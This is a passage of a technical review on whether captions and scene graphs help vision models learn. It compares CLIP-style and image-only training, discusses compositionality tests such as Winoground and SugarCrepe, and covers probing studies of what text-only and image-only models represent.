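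One possible reason is that web captions often name the make and model of a car. Two nearly identical cars then come with different words, so training rewards the network for noticing the small details that distinguish them. Flower species may differ enough in colour and shape for a network to separate them without names. If this is right, the gain comes from more precise names rather than from relations. Training a third network on the captions' words in random order would test this explanation.

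Liu and colleagues also compared the representations of the two networks, which had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, by searching for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one network and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in the caption-trained network tended to show the same type of object or contain the same text, even in different visual styles, while pairs that were similar only in the other network tended to share colours or style.

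A text encoder with more knowledge of language did not improve the results. Replacing the original encoder with Vicuna-7B, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, lowered the average score on the question-answering tests from 41.4% to 40.5%. A different form of the training penalty gave 40.8%.

The equal scores on documents and charts are weak evidence, because both networks scored low on tests where guessing earns some points. The comparison changed the training task as well as the annotation, because DINO, unlike CLIP, learns by matching different views of the same image. The same optimiser settings may also suit one method better than the other.

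### Two billion images

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained vision transformers with one to seven billion parameters on two billion web images, either with the captions (CLIP-style training) or without them (DINOv2, a successor to DINO). They then connected each frozen encoder to the same language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions about images.

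Among smaller models, those trained with captions did clearly better on questions about text and charts. The CLIP-style models largely stopped improving at about three billion parameters, while the image-only models continued to improve. At five billion parameters and above, the image-only models could exceed the CLIP-style models' average score. The gap on text and charts closed when the largest image-only model had processed eight billion images, counting repeats. Santurkar and colleagues had found that adding images without captions brought little improvement, but they used SimCLR and about a thousandth of the images.

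The training images must contain the relevant content. When Fan and colleagues trained the image-only models on ImageNet instead, making them larger did not help. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of single objects, whereas web images also include signs, labels and diagrams. A network can learn the shapes of letters and the layout of charts from web images without captions that transcribe them.

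The researchers tested this by changing which images the models were trained on. They used another model to find images containing text, which made up 50.3% of the collection, and images showing charts, tables or documents, which made up 1.3%. Every model in this comparison had two billion parameters and processed two billion images, with images repeated for the smaller collections.

| Training data | Average score, all questions (%) | Text and charts (%) |
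|---|---|---|
| All images, with captions | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| All images, no captions | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Images containing text, no captions | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Charts, tables and documents, no captions | 53.7 | 40.4 |

Choosing suitable images more than made up for the missing captions. However, Fan and colleagues trained the CLIP-style model only on the full collection, so the filtered comparison is not matched. Training only on captioned charts and documents might have improved the CLIP-style model too.

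Language also entered the experiment indirectly. The collection's curators had used the captions to select images covering a broad range of concepts, and the filtering model had learned from images and text. The language model that answered the questions had been trained further on questions about images, so it could partly compensate for differences between the encoders. The results show that an image encoder can do without captions during its own training, but they do not show that equally good training images would be available without text.

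Once a model has learned from a large collection of images, adding captions may change little. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reports that only one of ten models clearly improved at grouping written words by meaning when fine-tuned on captions.

### Birds, captions and background

Networks that are equally accurate can reach their answers in different ways. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (October 2026), Kibria and Lafond looked for such differences using 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph has markers for 15 parts of the bird, such as the beak and the wing, and ten captions that describe the bird's appearance without mentioning its species or the background.

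They started with two copies of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In the first stage, one copy learned to name the species and the other learned to produce the captions with the help of GPT-2, a small language model whose weights stayed mostly frozen. In the second stage, both copies trained on the species names for the same number of epochs. The copy trained only on labels reached a final accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 84.7% for the copy trained first on captions.

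The researchers then calculated saliency maps, which estimate how much each region of a picture contributes to the network's answer. One method used only the network's attention, and the other also used how the answer responds to changes in that attention. With the second method, the background had 68.5% of the saliency in the label-trained network and 61.4% in the caption-trained one. Average saliency near the marked parts of the bird was 1.13 times that on the rest of the bird with labels, and 1.22 times with captions. With the attention-only method, the background difference was smaller and the difference for the bird's parts almost disappeared (1.10 against 1.11).

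The effect on the background also appeared with photographs of cats and dogs, where the share fell from 52.8% to 47.9%. A captioning model had described the surroundings as well as the pet, so the shift does not seem to require captions that leave out the background. In a larger network trained on the birds, the share fell by about six points with one saliency method but by less than one point with the other.

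Masking parts of the photographs gave less clear results. When Kibria and Lafond covered the most salient regions first, the caption-trained network lost confidence faster, which they take as a sign that it relied more on those regions. But it also lost confidence faster when they covered the least salient regions first, so it may have been more sensitive to any masking.

The label-trained network practised naming species in both stages of training, while the other did so in only one. This could explain the small gap in accuracy and perhaps part of the difference in saliency. The statistical tests compared thousands of photographs but covered only three pairs of trained networks. The captions mainly list features, such as a black crown and a brown belly. The dataset also includes checklists of such features, so a third network could learn from them without sentences. If its saliency changed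 in the same way, the cause would be the naming of parts rather than the language.

### Adding only the similarities between classes

All the captions so far describe individual images. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, from the same month, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) kept the images and their labels and added only a text description of each class. Every photograph of a dog has the same description, so the text adds no information about what an individual picture shows.

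In their first method, explicit guidance, a frozen language model turns the class descriptions into vectors. Training combines the usual classification penalty with a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l\rVert^2$$

For a batch of N images, S_v is the table of cosine similarities between the image representations, and S_l is the table of similarities between the descriptions of their classes. The weight λ controls how much the second term matters. If the descriptions of dogs and wolves have a similarity of 0.8 and those of dogs and bookcases 0.1, training pushes the image representations towards the same pattern of similarities.

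The second method, implicit guidance, places a frozen part of a language model between the image network and the classifier and trains the rest on the labels alone. The table shows the accuracy of both methods on new images from the training datasets.

| Dataset and network | Labels only (%) | Explicit guidance (%) | Implicit guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
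| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.0 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 58.7 | 65.6 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.4 |
| ImageNet-100, vision transformer | 54.8 | 56.2 | 55.1 |

Explicit guidance helped most on TinyImageNet and on ImageNet-100 with a ResNet-50. The vision transformer gained only 1.4 points on the same images. Gowda and colleagues suggest that attention may already capture some of the structure the descriptions provide.

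Both methods also made networks rely less on misleading cues. In one test, nearly all the women in the training photographs had blonde hair and the men did not. A network trained only on labels classified 27.7% of the women without blonde hair correctly. Explicit guidance raised this to 47.7% and implicit guidance to 53.8%. In another test, waterbirds appeared only in front of water during training. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with explicit guidance and to 20.2% with implicit guidance, so the background still misled the networks most of the time. When an object had the shape of one class and the surface texture of another, both methods made the networks more likely to classify it by shape.

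The similarities between classes may not explain all of these gains. Each of the two tests with misleading cues has only two classes, so the table of description similarities contains only two values, 1 for images of the same class and another number for images of different classes. Such a table can't show that a dog is more like a wolf than like a bookcase. Training on it still pushes the representations of all images in a class towards a single direction, much as neural collapse does, which could make a network less sensitive to backgrounds and hair colour.

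The results with more classes are mixed too. CIFAR-100 gained only 0.6 points, though its 100 classes should have brought a clear benefit if knowledge of which classes are alike were the main cause. TinyImageNet gained 6.9 points, but with a weight λ of 100 instead of 15. Assigning each class the description of another class would show how much the content of the descriptions matters. A frozen block with random weights would test whether implicit guidance depends on language at all.

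### Language and scale

Two apparent advantages of training with language disappear when the images are matched. CLIP is no more robust than a classifier trained on the same photographs, and networks trained on ten million images with and without captions recognise ImageNet's categories equally well.

The advantage in reading text remains when the images are matched but disappears at sufficient scale. Captions seem to reduce the data and model size needed here, since they direct a smaller network towards content that a larger one can learn from the images alone. The size of this reduction depends on how often the images contain text.

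The gap on car models also remains when the images are matched, and it is the largest advantage for captions over image-only training in any matched comparison. It is still unclear whether this gap would disappear with scale, because Fan and colleagues' main tests do not require such fine distinctions. A name can contain information that is barely visible in a picture, so the gap may close more slowly than the one for text. It is also unclear whether large image-only networks still group pictures by colour and style, or whether saliency would still shift from the background to the bird with larger training sets.

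Where captions do help, much of the benefit could come from naming more things or naming them more precisely. But most of these tests measure only whether a network recognizes what is in a picture. A network that represented the dog, the ball and the grass, but not that the dog was chasing the ball, would score almost as well on them, so the experiments can't rule out that captions also teach relations. Scene graphs and captions with reordered words test this more directly.

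## Experiments on whether captions and scene graphs teach relations

The caption "a horse eating grass" names two things and states which one is eating the other. To test whether a network has learned the relation as well as the names, researchers give it a picture and two captions that use the same words in different orders, then check which caption it matches to the picture.

### Choosing between a caption and its reversal

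Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a large test of this kind from Visual Genome's scene graphs. They cropped each photograph to two related objects and paired it with a true caption and its reverse, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The test has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations, and random guessing scores 50%.

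Averaged over the relations, CLIP chose correctly 56% of the time for spatial relations and 61% for verbs. BLIP scored 66% and 56%, and it assigned an 81% probability to the grass eating the horse. Some models were better at matching properties to objects, such as deciding whether the cat was crouched and the door open or the other way round. BLIP scored 88% on this task, but CLIP scored only 62%.

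In another test, the models had to pick the original COCO caption over four scrambled versions. CLIP succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Why matching the words is enough

The captions that trained these models do state relations, so the likely explanation lies in what CLIP-style training rewards. For picture i in a batch of N captions, the penalty is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

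where s_ij is the model's score for picture i with caption j. The penalty is small whenever the right caption scores well above all the others in the batch.

Suppose a text encoder ignores word order, so that "a horse eating grass" and "grass eating a horse" get the same vector. The batch contains a picture of a horse eating grass, its caption, and three captions about a car, a beach and a plate of pasta. The encoder scores the right caption 10 and the other three 0. A second encoder gives these four captions the same scores but takes word order into account, and would score the reversed caption 5. The two encoders receive these penalties for the picture:

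| Captions in the batch | Encoder that ignores order | Encoder that uses order |
|---|---|---|
| The four captions | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| The four captions and "grass eating a horse" | 0.69 | 0.007 |

The two encoders do equally well with the four ordinary captions, so training on those captions does not push the first one to change. When the reversed caption is added, the first encoder must give it the same score as the right caption, so its penalty cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69.

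Reversed captions are rare in ordinary data. Some describe scenes that no photograph shows, such as grass eating a horse. Even in batches of about 32,000 captions, the size Radford and colleagues used, a picture of a dog chasing a man seldom appears with one of a man chasing a dog. If one picture in 10,000 shares a batch with its reversed caption, ignoring word order adds only about 0.00007 to the average penalty.

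Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that word order also matters little for finding the right caption for a picture in a large collection, the task that CLIP-style training imitates. Most models lost little accuracy when the researchers scrambled the words of every caption, or cut every picture into nine pieces and rearranged them. The researchers also cite an experiment by Tejankar and colleagues in which training on unordered words instead of captions did little harm to zero-shot classification.

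According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the problem persists even in large versions of CLIP and SigLIP, a later model of the same type, because their training data rarely contains contrasting captions.

### Newer models on Winoground

Winoground, a test from 2022, has 400 items, each with two pictures and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, and each fits one of the pictures. A model passes an item only if it picks the right caption for both pictures and the right picture for both captions. A model that assigned scores at random would pass one item in six, as Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) prove in *Test-Time Matching*.

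The table shows their results for SigLIP and GPT-4.1, and results for the other models from Bhattacharya's *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026).

| System | Items passed (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 9.0 |
| SigLIP | 10.3 |
| Random scores | 16.7 |
| BLIP | 20.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8 |
| People | 85.5 |

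LLaVA, Qwen3-VL and GPT-4.1, which are generative models that produce text in response to pictures and text, do much better than CLIP-style models. Qwen3-VL's exact score is uncertain because Bhattacharya describes its scoring in two incompatible ways. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models probably score higher. Training CLIP-style models on longer captions has not closed the gap, according to *Long Story Short* (2025).

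The generative models also have more parameters, more training data and a language model that already handles word order, so the gap does not show that generating text teaches relations better than matching captions does.

CLIP and SigLIP score below chance because the test is strict about a kind of error unrelated to word order. Suppose a model gives these scores to an item.

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
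|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 (fits caption 1) | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Picture 2 (fits caption 2) | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The model picks the right caption for each picture, but it fails the item because picture 1 has the higher score for both captions. Zhu and colleagues instead compare the total scores of the two complete pairings. The correct pairing totals 0.57 and the wrong one 0.55, so the model passes.

SigLIP scores 67% and GPT-4.1 91.4% by this measure. Guessing now scores 50%, and the human figure of 85.5% comes from the stricter rule, so GPT-4.1's result doesn't show that the model outperforms people. SigLIP's result suggests that CLIP-style models learn something about how words combine, but that this signal is weak compared with their general preference for one picture or caption over another.

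### Swapped captions as wrong answers

Reversed captions can be added to batches that lack them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues continued training CLIP on COCO and gave each picture an extra caption with two nouns, adjectives, verbs or phrases swapped. For example, "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" could become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". These extra captions, called hard negatives, are added to the sum in the penalty as wrong answers. The researchers also added similar pictures to each batch.

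The resulting model, NegCLIP, chose the right relation 81% of the time, up from 63% for CLIP. On the test with four scrambled captions, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. NegCLIP lost little accuracy on ordinary image classification.

However, a model can do well on these tests without using the image, because the wrong captions are often ungrammatical or describe something implausible, such as grass eating a horse. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten existing test tasks, these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

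Generative models can benefit from the same flaw. In tests by Herzig and colleagues, an early version of LLaVA picked the original COCO caption over scrambled versions 97.5% of the time but passed only 13% of Winoground's items.

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement test, SugarCrepe, with 7,512 examples. They had ChatGPT write sensible, fluent wrong captions and removed any that actually fit the picture. For example, if a picture shows a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant, the wrong caption has the elephant behind the fence looking at the woman. The researchers then selected examples so that plausibility and grammar favoured the wrong caption as often as the right one. The table compares accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions with accuracy on the older kind.

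| Model | Older swaps (%) | SugarCrepe swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| CLIP, further trained on COCO captions | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| CLIP, further trained on COCO with swapped captions | 94.5 | 76.2 |
| People | 100 | 99.5 |

Adding swapped captions raised scores by 25.7 points on the older test but only 5.4 on SugarCrepe, compared with further training on ordinary captions alone. Much of the apparent gain on the older test therefore came from recognising odd sentences. On SugarCrepe, ordinary COCO captions account for more of the total improvement than swapped captions do.

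Scaling up CLIP models improved their ability to identify objects much more than their ability to tell how those objects are arranged. On SugarCrepe, the best of the 17 models scored 97% when one object in the caption was replaced, but none scored above 68% when two objects were swapped. *COCO-Tree* (2025) reports that generative models now do very well on SugarCrepe overall.

### Spotting a change or understanding it

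Training with hard negatives allows another shortcut. Every altered caption in the training data is wrong, so a model can reduce its penalty by detecting that a caption was altered, without learning how the alteration changes its meaning.

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* by adding a third caption that rewords the original without changing its meaning. If the original is "cutting board next to pan", the wrong caption replaces "next to" with "far from", and the reworded caption replaces it with "near". The model succeeds only if both correct captions score higher than the wrong one.

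DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP trained with hard negatives and captions from a language model. It scored 87.6% at ranking the correct caption above a wrong one made by replacing words, but 48.9% when a harmless rewording of the correct caption also had to score higher than the wrong one. Part of this drop is expected because chance accuracy falls from 50% to 33%. But DAC-LLM also gave the harmless rewordings a slightly lower average score than the wrong captions, while CLIP did not. On the stricter test, DAC-LLM scored only about two points higher than CLIP's 46.8%.

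The gains from swapping words held up better. When the rewording only changed the order in which a caption mentions two objects, NegCLIP scored 56.7% and CLIP 49.6%. Kamath and colleagues also trained a model on both wrong captions and rewordings that kept the meaning. It scored 58.0% on replaced words and 61.1% on swaps, still far below the human scores of 97% and 100%.

Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, combined the same two ingredients differently. They placed two unrelated pictures side by side and joined their captions, then made a wrong caption by swapping a word between the two. Each double picture also had four correct captions, so the model could not treat every change of wording as an error.

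They tested the model with SugarCrepe++, which requires it to prefer both "The dog is chasing a cat" and "The cat is being chased by a dog" to "The cat is chasing a dog". On swapped captions, CLIP scored 45.7%, DAC-LLM 32.2%, NegCLIP 56.4% and the best version of the new model 61.5%. So some of the improvement remains when the model must also accept rewordings that keep the meaning. On Winoground, though, the new model passed only 10.7% of the items, compared with 8.7% for CLIP and 8.0% for NegCLIP.

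### Training on scene graphs

Scene graphs can also supply wrong captions for training. Herzig and colleagues used Visual Genome's graphs to continue training BLIP in three ways. They wrote the graphs out as text. They edited the graphs to make wrong captions, for example by reversing a relation. They also trained the image encoder to predict the objects and relations in the graph, adding extra vectors, called tokens, to its input for these predictions. The table shows how many Winoground items each version passed.

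| Further training of BLIP | Items passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0 |
| Visual Genome's own descriptions | 16.0 |
| Graphs written out as text | 16.5 |
| The same, with wrong captions from edited graphs | 19.0 |
| The same, with prediction of the graph from the image | 21.5 |
| All three methods, but with every relation removed from the graphs | 15.8 |

Stating the relations in text made almost no difference compared with ordinary descriptions. The gap was half a percentage point, or two of the 400 items. Gains were larger when training penalised a model for getting the graph wrong.

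Removing the relations from the graphs but keeping the objects and their attributes eliminated nearly all of the improvement. Keeping a random 30% of each graph, including some relations, still gave 18.0%. This is fairly direct evidence that the relations themselves helped, not just the longer list of named things. But it comes from one small test on which BLIP started below chance and ended only five points above it. The same method raised CLIP's score only from 8.0% to 9.8%.

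Bugliarello, Nematzadeh and Hendricks (2023), in *Weakly-Supervised Learning of Visual Relations in Multimodal Pretraining*, added scene graphs during the main training instead of afterwards. Their first method, verbalized scene graphs, joins eight relations from a graph, such as "person wear helmet", into one caption. Their second, masked relation classification, encodes the picture twice, once showing only the first of two related objects and once showing only the second. The network then chooses the relation between them from a list of 310.

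The main comparison used X-VLM, a network that already learns where objects are, and about 13 million images, fewer than 1% of which had scene graphs. On a test of judging whether a sentence about a spatial relation is true, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 63.5%. On VALSE, where the wrong caption differs from the correct one by one phrase, it rose from 71.3% to 73.3%.

A second network, ALBEF, which had not learned to locate objects, gained 1.9 points on the spatial test but lost 1.8 on VALSE. It may be hard to learn how objects relate before learning to find them. But Bugliarello and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of two or three points could be partly due to chance.

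The gains were much larger when models had to match pictures with whole paragraphs. X-VLM improved from 80.3% to 89.3% in one direction and from 76.8% to 88.8% in the other. Most of the improvement came from the verbalized graphs, and including eight relations worked better than including three. But eight relations also name more objects than three do, and the pictures in this test come from Visual Genome, which all the models had trained on. Shuffling the relations between objects in the graphs would show whether the gain came from the relations or the additional object names.

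### Larger scene-graph datasets

People can annotate only a limited number of images, so newer datasets rely on AI models. *Synthetic Visual Genome* (2025) has 5.6 million relationships for 146,000 images, or about 38 per image, which is twice as many per image as in the original Visual Genome. *From Data to Modeling* (2025) uses MegaSG, a dataset of a million images annotated by Gemini 1.5 Flash, to train models that produce scene graphs. *SCLARO* (2025) links descriptions of relations to the image regions that show them, specifically for CLIP-style training.

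These datasets provide more scene graphs, but size alone may not help much. In the experiments by Herzig and colleagues, relations written as text helped little until incorrect versions were included. The datasets' annotations also depend on models that can misjudge relations. *Synthetic Visual Genome* notes that even the leading models of its time struggled with interactions between objects.

### Image encoder or text encoder

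A better score on any of these tests could come from either the image encoder or the text encoder. If only the text encoder improves, the captions have not changed the abstractions the network forms from images.

The text encoder has room to improve. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their vectors. It recovered 13.2% of captions exactly from the vectors of a small CLIP model and 28.6% from NegCLIP's. For captions like "a cat chasing a dog", the figures were 6.6% and 39.4%, so hard negatives changed the text encoder considerably. With an encoder built for the purpose, recovery reached 92.9% overall, so a single vector can hold the information.

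Captions and scene graphs may have changed little on the image side. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on artificial scenes containing, for example, a red cube and a blue sphere. Given the right caption and one with the colours swapped, CLIP matched the picture to the right one only 58% of the time. Yet linear probes recovered the colour of a given object with 96% accuracy from CLIP's image vectors and 100% from its text vectors.

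The baseline for these probes is higher than the 12% expected from guessing. When the researchers trained encoders to record which colours were present without linking them to objects, probes still reached 66% on images and 85% on text. Probes on CLIP's image vectors score clearly above the 66% image baseline.

Koishigarina and colleagues then froze both encoders and trained a single linear layer on top of the text vectors, using captions with swapped words as wrong answers. On the artificial scenes, correct matches rose to 95%. On the relation test of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the layer raised CLIP's score from 63% to 82%, compared with 81% for NegCLIP. On SugarCrepe's swaps, CLIP with the layer scored 74% and NegCLIP scored 75%.

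So NegCLIP's gains on these tests do not require any change to the image encoder. The model of Peleg and colleagues also supports this, since they trained only its text encoder. The artificial scenes provide the clearest evidence, because a red cube is as plausible as a blue one. On the relation test, by contrast, the linear layer may have learned partly to lower the scores of implausible captions.

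The probes don't show that captions taught the image encoder to link colours with objects, because a network trained only on images might also link them, and the main comparisons did not include one. The probes also tested whether the encoder links objects with their colours and other attributes, which is easier than telling a dog that is chasing from one being chased.

The best evidence that the image encoder learns relations comes from Herzig and colleagues, who trained BLIP to predict scene graphs and raised its Winoground score from 19.0% to 21.5%, a gain of ten items. When they made the predictions from the encoder's ordinary summary vector instead of from extra tokens, the score was only 17.5%. Training on relations seems to have helped mainly when the encoder had separate capacity for them. A more direct test than caption matching would be to probe the frozen image vectors, before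 and after such training, for who is acting on whom.

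## Probing studies of models trained on text alone or images alone

The training data of a text-only language model includes the word "red" but not the colour, and that of an image-only vision model may include a sign reading "Berlin" but no explanation of what the word means. Probing the frozen representations of such models can reveal which abstractions they form about things their data never shows directly.

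### Colour words without colours

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how language models represent colour words with how people see colour. They used a dataset in which 51 people had named 330 colour chips, and placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. They took representations of 18 common colour terms from BERT and two similar models, using the same set of simple sentences for every term.

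With RSA, the best layer of BERT had a rank correlation of 0.24 with CIELAB. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. FastText, a word embedding, reached 0.23, and counts of the words within three places of each colour term reached 0.17. So text contains some information about which colours look alike, and much of it seems to be in which words occur near each other.

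The researchers also trained linear probes to predict a chip's position in CIELAB. Because a probe with thousands of inputs can memorise its training examples, they added a control task in which each chip was given the position of another chip chosen at random. A probe's selectivity is the share of variation it explains on the real task minus the share it explains on the control task. BERT's selectivity was 0.76, and the word counts and fastText scored between 0.70 and 0.72.

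These high scores rule out memorisation, but the structure may not have come from the language models. The researchers represented each chip by averaging the vectors of the terms people had used to name it. Similar chips get similar mixtures of names, so their averages would be close even if every term had a random vector. Shuffling the positions removes both this effect of the naming data and any contribution from the model. A baseline with random term vectors would separate the two. The RSA result doesn't have this problem, but it is much weaker.

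### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the Llama-2 language models tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures and artworks, along with news headlines. They trained linear probes to predict each item's coordinates or date from the activations at the end of its name or headline. On items the probes had not been trained on, those for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in position for places around the world, and 84% of the variation in year of death for historical figures. Nonlinear probes did little better. The theory of co-occurrence may explain why linear probes work here.

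However, the map could come from the probe's training rather than from the model. If the model represented only which country each place is in, a probe trained on coordinates could still learn to put every French place in the middle of France and every Japanese place in the middle of Japan. Its predictions would look like a map, even though the model did not represent where France and Japan are.

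Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The predictions tended to lie in the right direction but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence for a real map, since the model could also have features for regions that cross national borders. Leaving out a whole century had less effect on predicted dates, raising the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119.

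### How much the names give away

A place name can also reveal its location through its spelling. A name ending in "-shire" is probably in England, for example. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score that a predictor reaches from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

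$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

where R² is the share of variation explained. For the place names, Garg calculated the floor from counts of two- to four-letter sequences and set the ceiling to 1. The following table applies this to the largest Llama-2 model.

| Places | Floor from spelling | Probe | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
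| World | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |

The world map passes this test, but the New York map does not. Many of the New York names contain a borough or a number, which could explain the whole score.

Garg also rechecked a transformer trained on the moves of Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, which is below the 80% baseline from recording who placed each disc and ignoring flips. But a probe for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent was right 99% of the time, against a baseline of 81%. The network represented the board in terms of "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. A probe may therefore fail because the researcher looked for the wrong abstraction.

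A probe can also score lower because the data has become less informative. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies. On a different kind of data, a probe's score for one statistic fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of the gap, 78% before and 82% after.

### Information that a model has but may not use

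Even a probe that scores far above its baseline may have found a representation that the model doesn't use, like the word grids of Lepori and colleagues. To test whether the model uses a representation, researchers must change it and observe what happens to the output.

Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes. They found some that tracked location and others that tracked dates. In the smallest model, they fixed one date neuron at a range of values while the model completed sentences saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19...". Changing the value changed the predicted decade in all three cases. The model therefore uses this neuron to produce dates, at least in sentences of this kind. The experiment did not test whether the model uses its map of places, for example to work out which of two cities is further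 north.

### What language models miss about the senses

People learn what a flower is by seeing and smelling flowers as well as by hearing about them, so it is hard to tell what language contributes. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes language models as a way to separate these sources.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales covered general properties, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six measured how strongly people experience the concept through a given sense, including touch, taste and internal sensations. Five measured how strongly they experience it by moving a given part of the body.

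The researchers calculated how well each model agreed with individual people and compared this with how well people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed with people less than other people did.

| Model | Training data | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
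| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Controlling for concreteness left the pattern almost unchanged, so the gap was not simply due to concrete words being harder. Xu and colleagues give two possible reasons why results were worst for movement. Text may seldom describe how people move when they use something, or such knowledge may require a body. Better text could close the gap if the first reason is right, but not if the second is.

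GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision, and Gemini's improvement over PaLM showed the same pattern more weakly. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images helped, but the models also differ in other ways. On taste, GPT-3.5 fell 2.8 standard deviations short of the agreement between people, while GPT-4 nearly matched it, although pictures show little about taste. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a language model trained on text, performed comparably to GPT-4. Training on images may have helped, but a better text model can apparently achieve much of the same improvement.

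The models were mostly from 2023, and the study measured their answers instead of their activations, so a model could represent how a rose smells and still give poor ratings. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Wu and colleagues later improved such ratings substantially by fine-tuning models on some of the human ratings. The fine-tuning may have made existing knowledge easier to express, or the human ratings may have supplied information missing from the text.

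Language models also differ from people on abstract concepts. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), they anchor the meaning of such concepts differently.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) varied the mix of text used to train language models and concluded that they acquire abilities useful for vision before they receive any images. Reasoning skills in particular carry over from text to visual tasks. This is consistent with the results on the senses, since reasoning about a picture is different from estimating how strongly a word relates to smell.

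### Words as pictures

In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues tested the reverse question of whether a model trained only on images can learn what words mean. They printed each of 1,481 words and names and 80 made-up words on the same 96 text-free photographs, in various fonts, sizes, colours and positions.

Each picture had a matched control with the same photograph and a patch of scrambled texture in place of the letters. The researchers subtracted the network's representation of the control from its representation of the word, and averaged the difference over the photographs:

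$$\hat{\tau}_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(\text{photo } s \text{ with word } w) - f(\text{photo } s \text{ with scrambled } w)\big]$$

Here f maps a picture to the network's representation of it. The subtraction removes the effects of the photograph and of having a patch of colour in that place. The researchers then subtracted the average over the whole vocabulary, so the resulting vector shows how a word differs from other words.

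For the two largest versions of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, words with related meanings ended up close together. In DINOv3-H, one of the two, the nearest neighbours of "germany" were "berlin", "vienna" and "edelweiss". In the largest DINOv2 model, they were "meatloaf", "gatorade" and "heineken".

The next table shows how often a word's partner was among its ten nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. Guessing would find the partner 0.6% of the time. The look-alikes are partners that differ from the word by one letter, like "touch" and "torch".

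| Model | Training data | Capital of a country (%) | Synonym (%) | Look-alike (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-H | Images | 60 | 6 | 61 |
| DINOv3-7B | Images | 60 | 10 | 62 |
| DINOv2, three sizes | Images | 0–2 | 0–1 | 35–44 |
| CLIP-B | Images and captions | 55 | 20 | 85 |
| Untrained network | None | 2 | 1 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B, given the words as text | Text | 97 | 74 | 24 |

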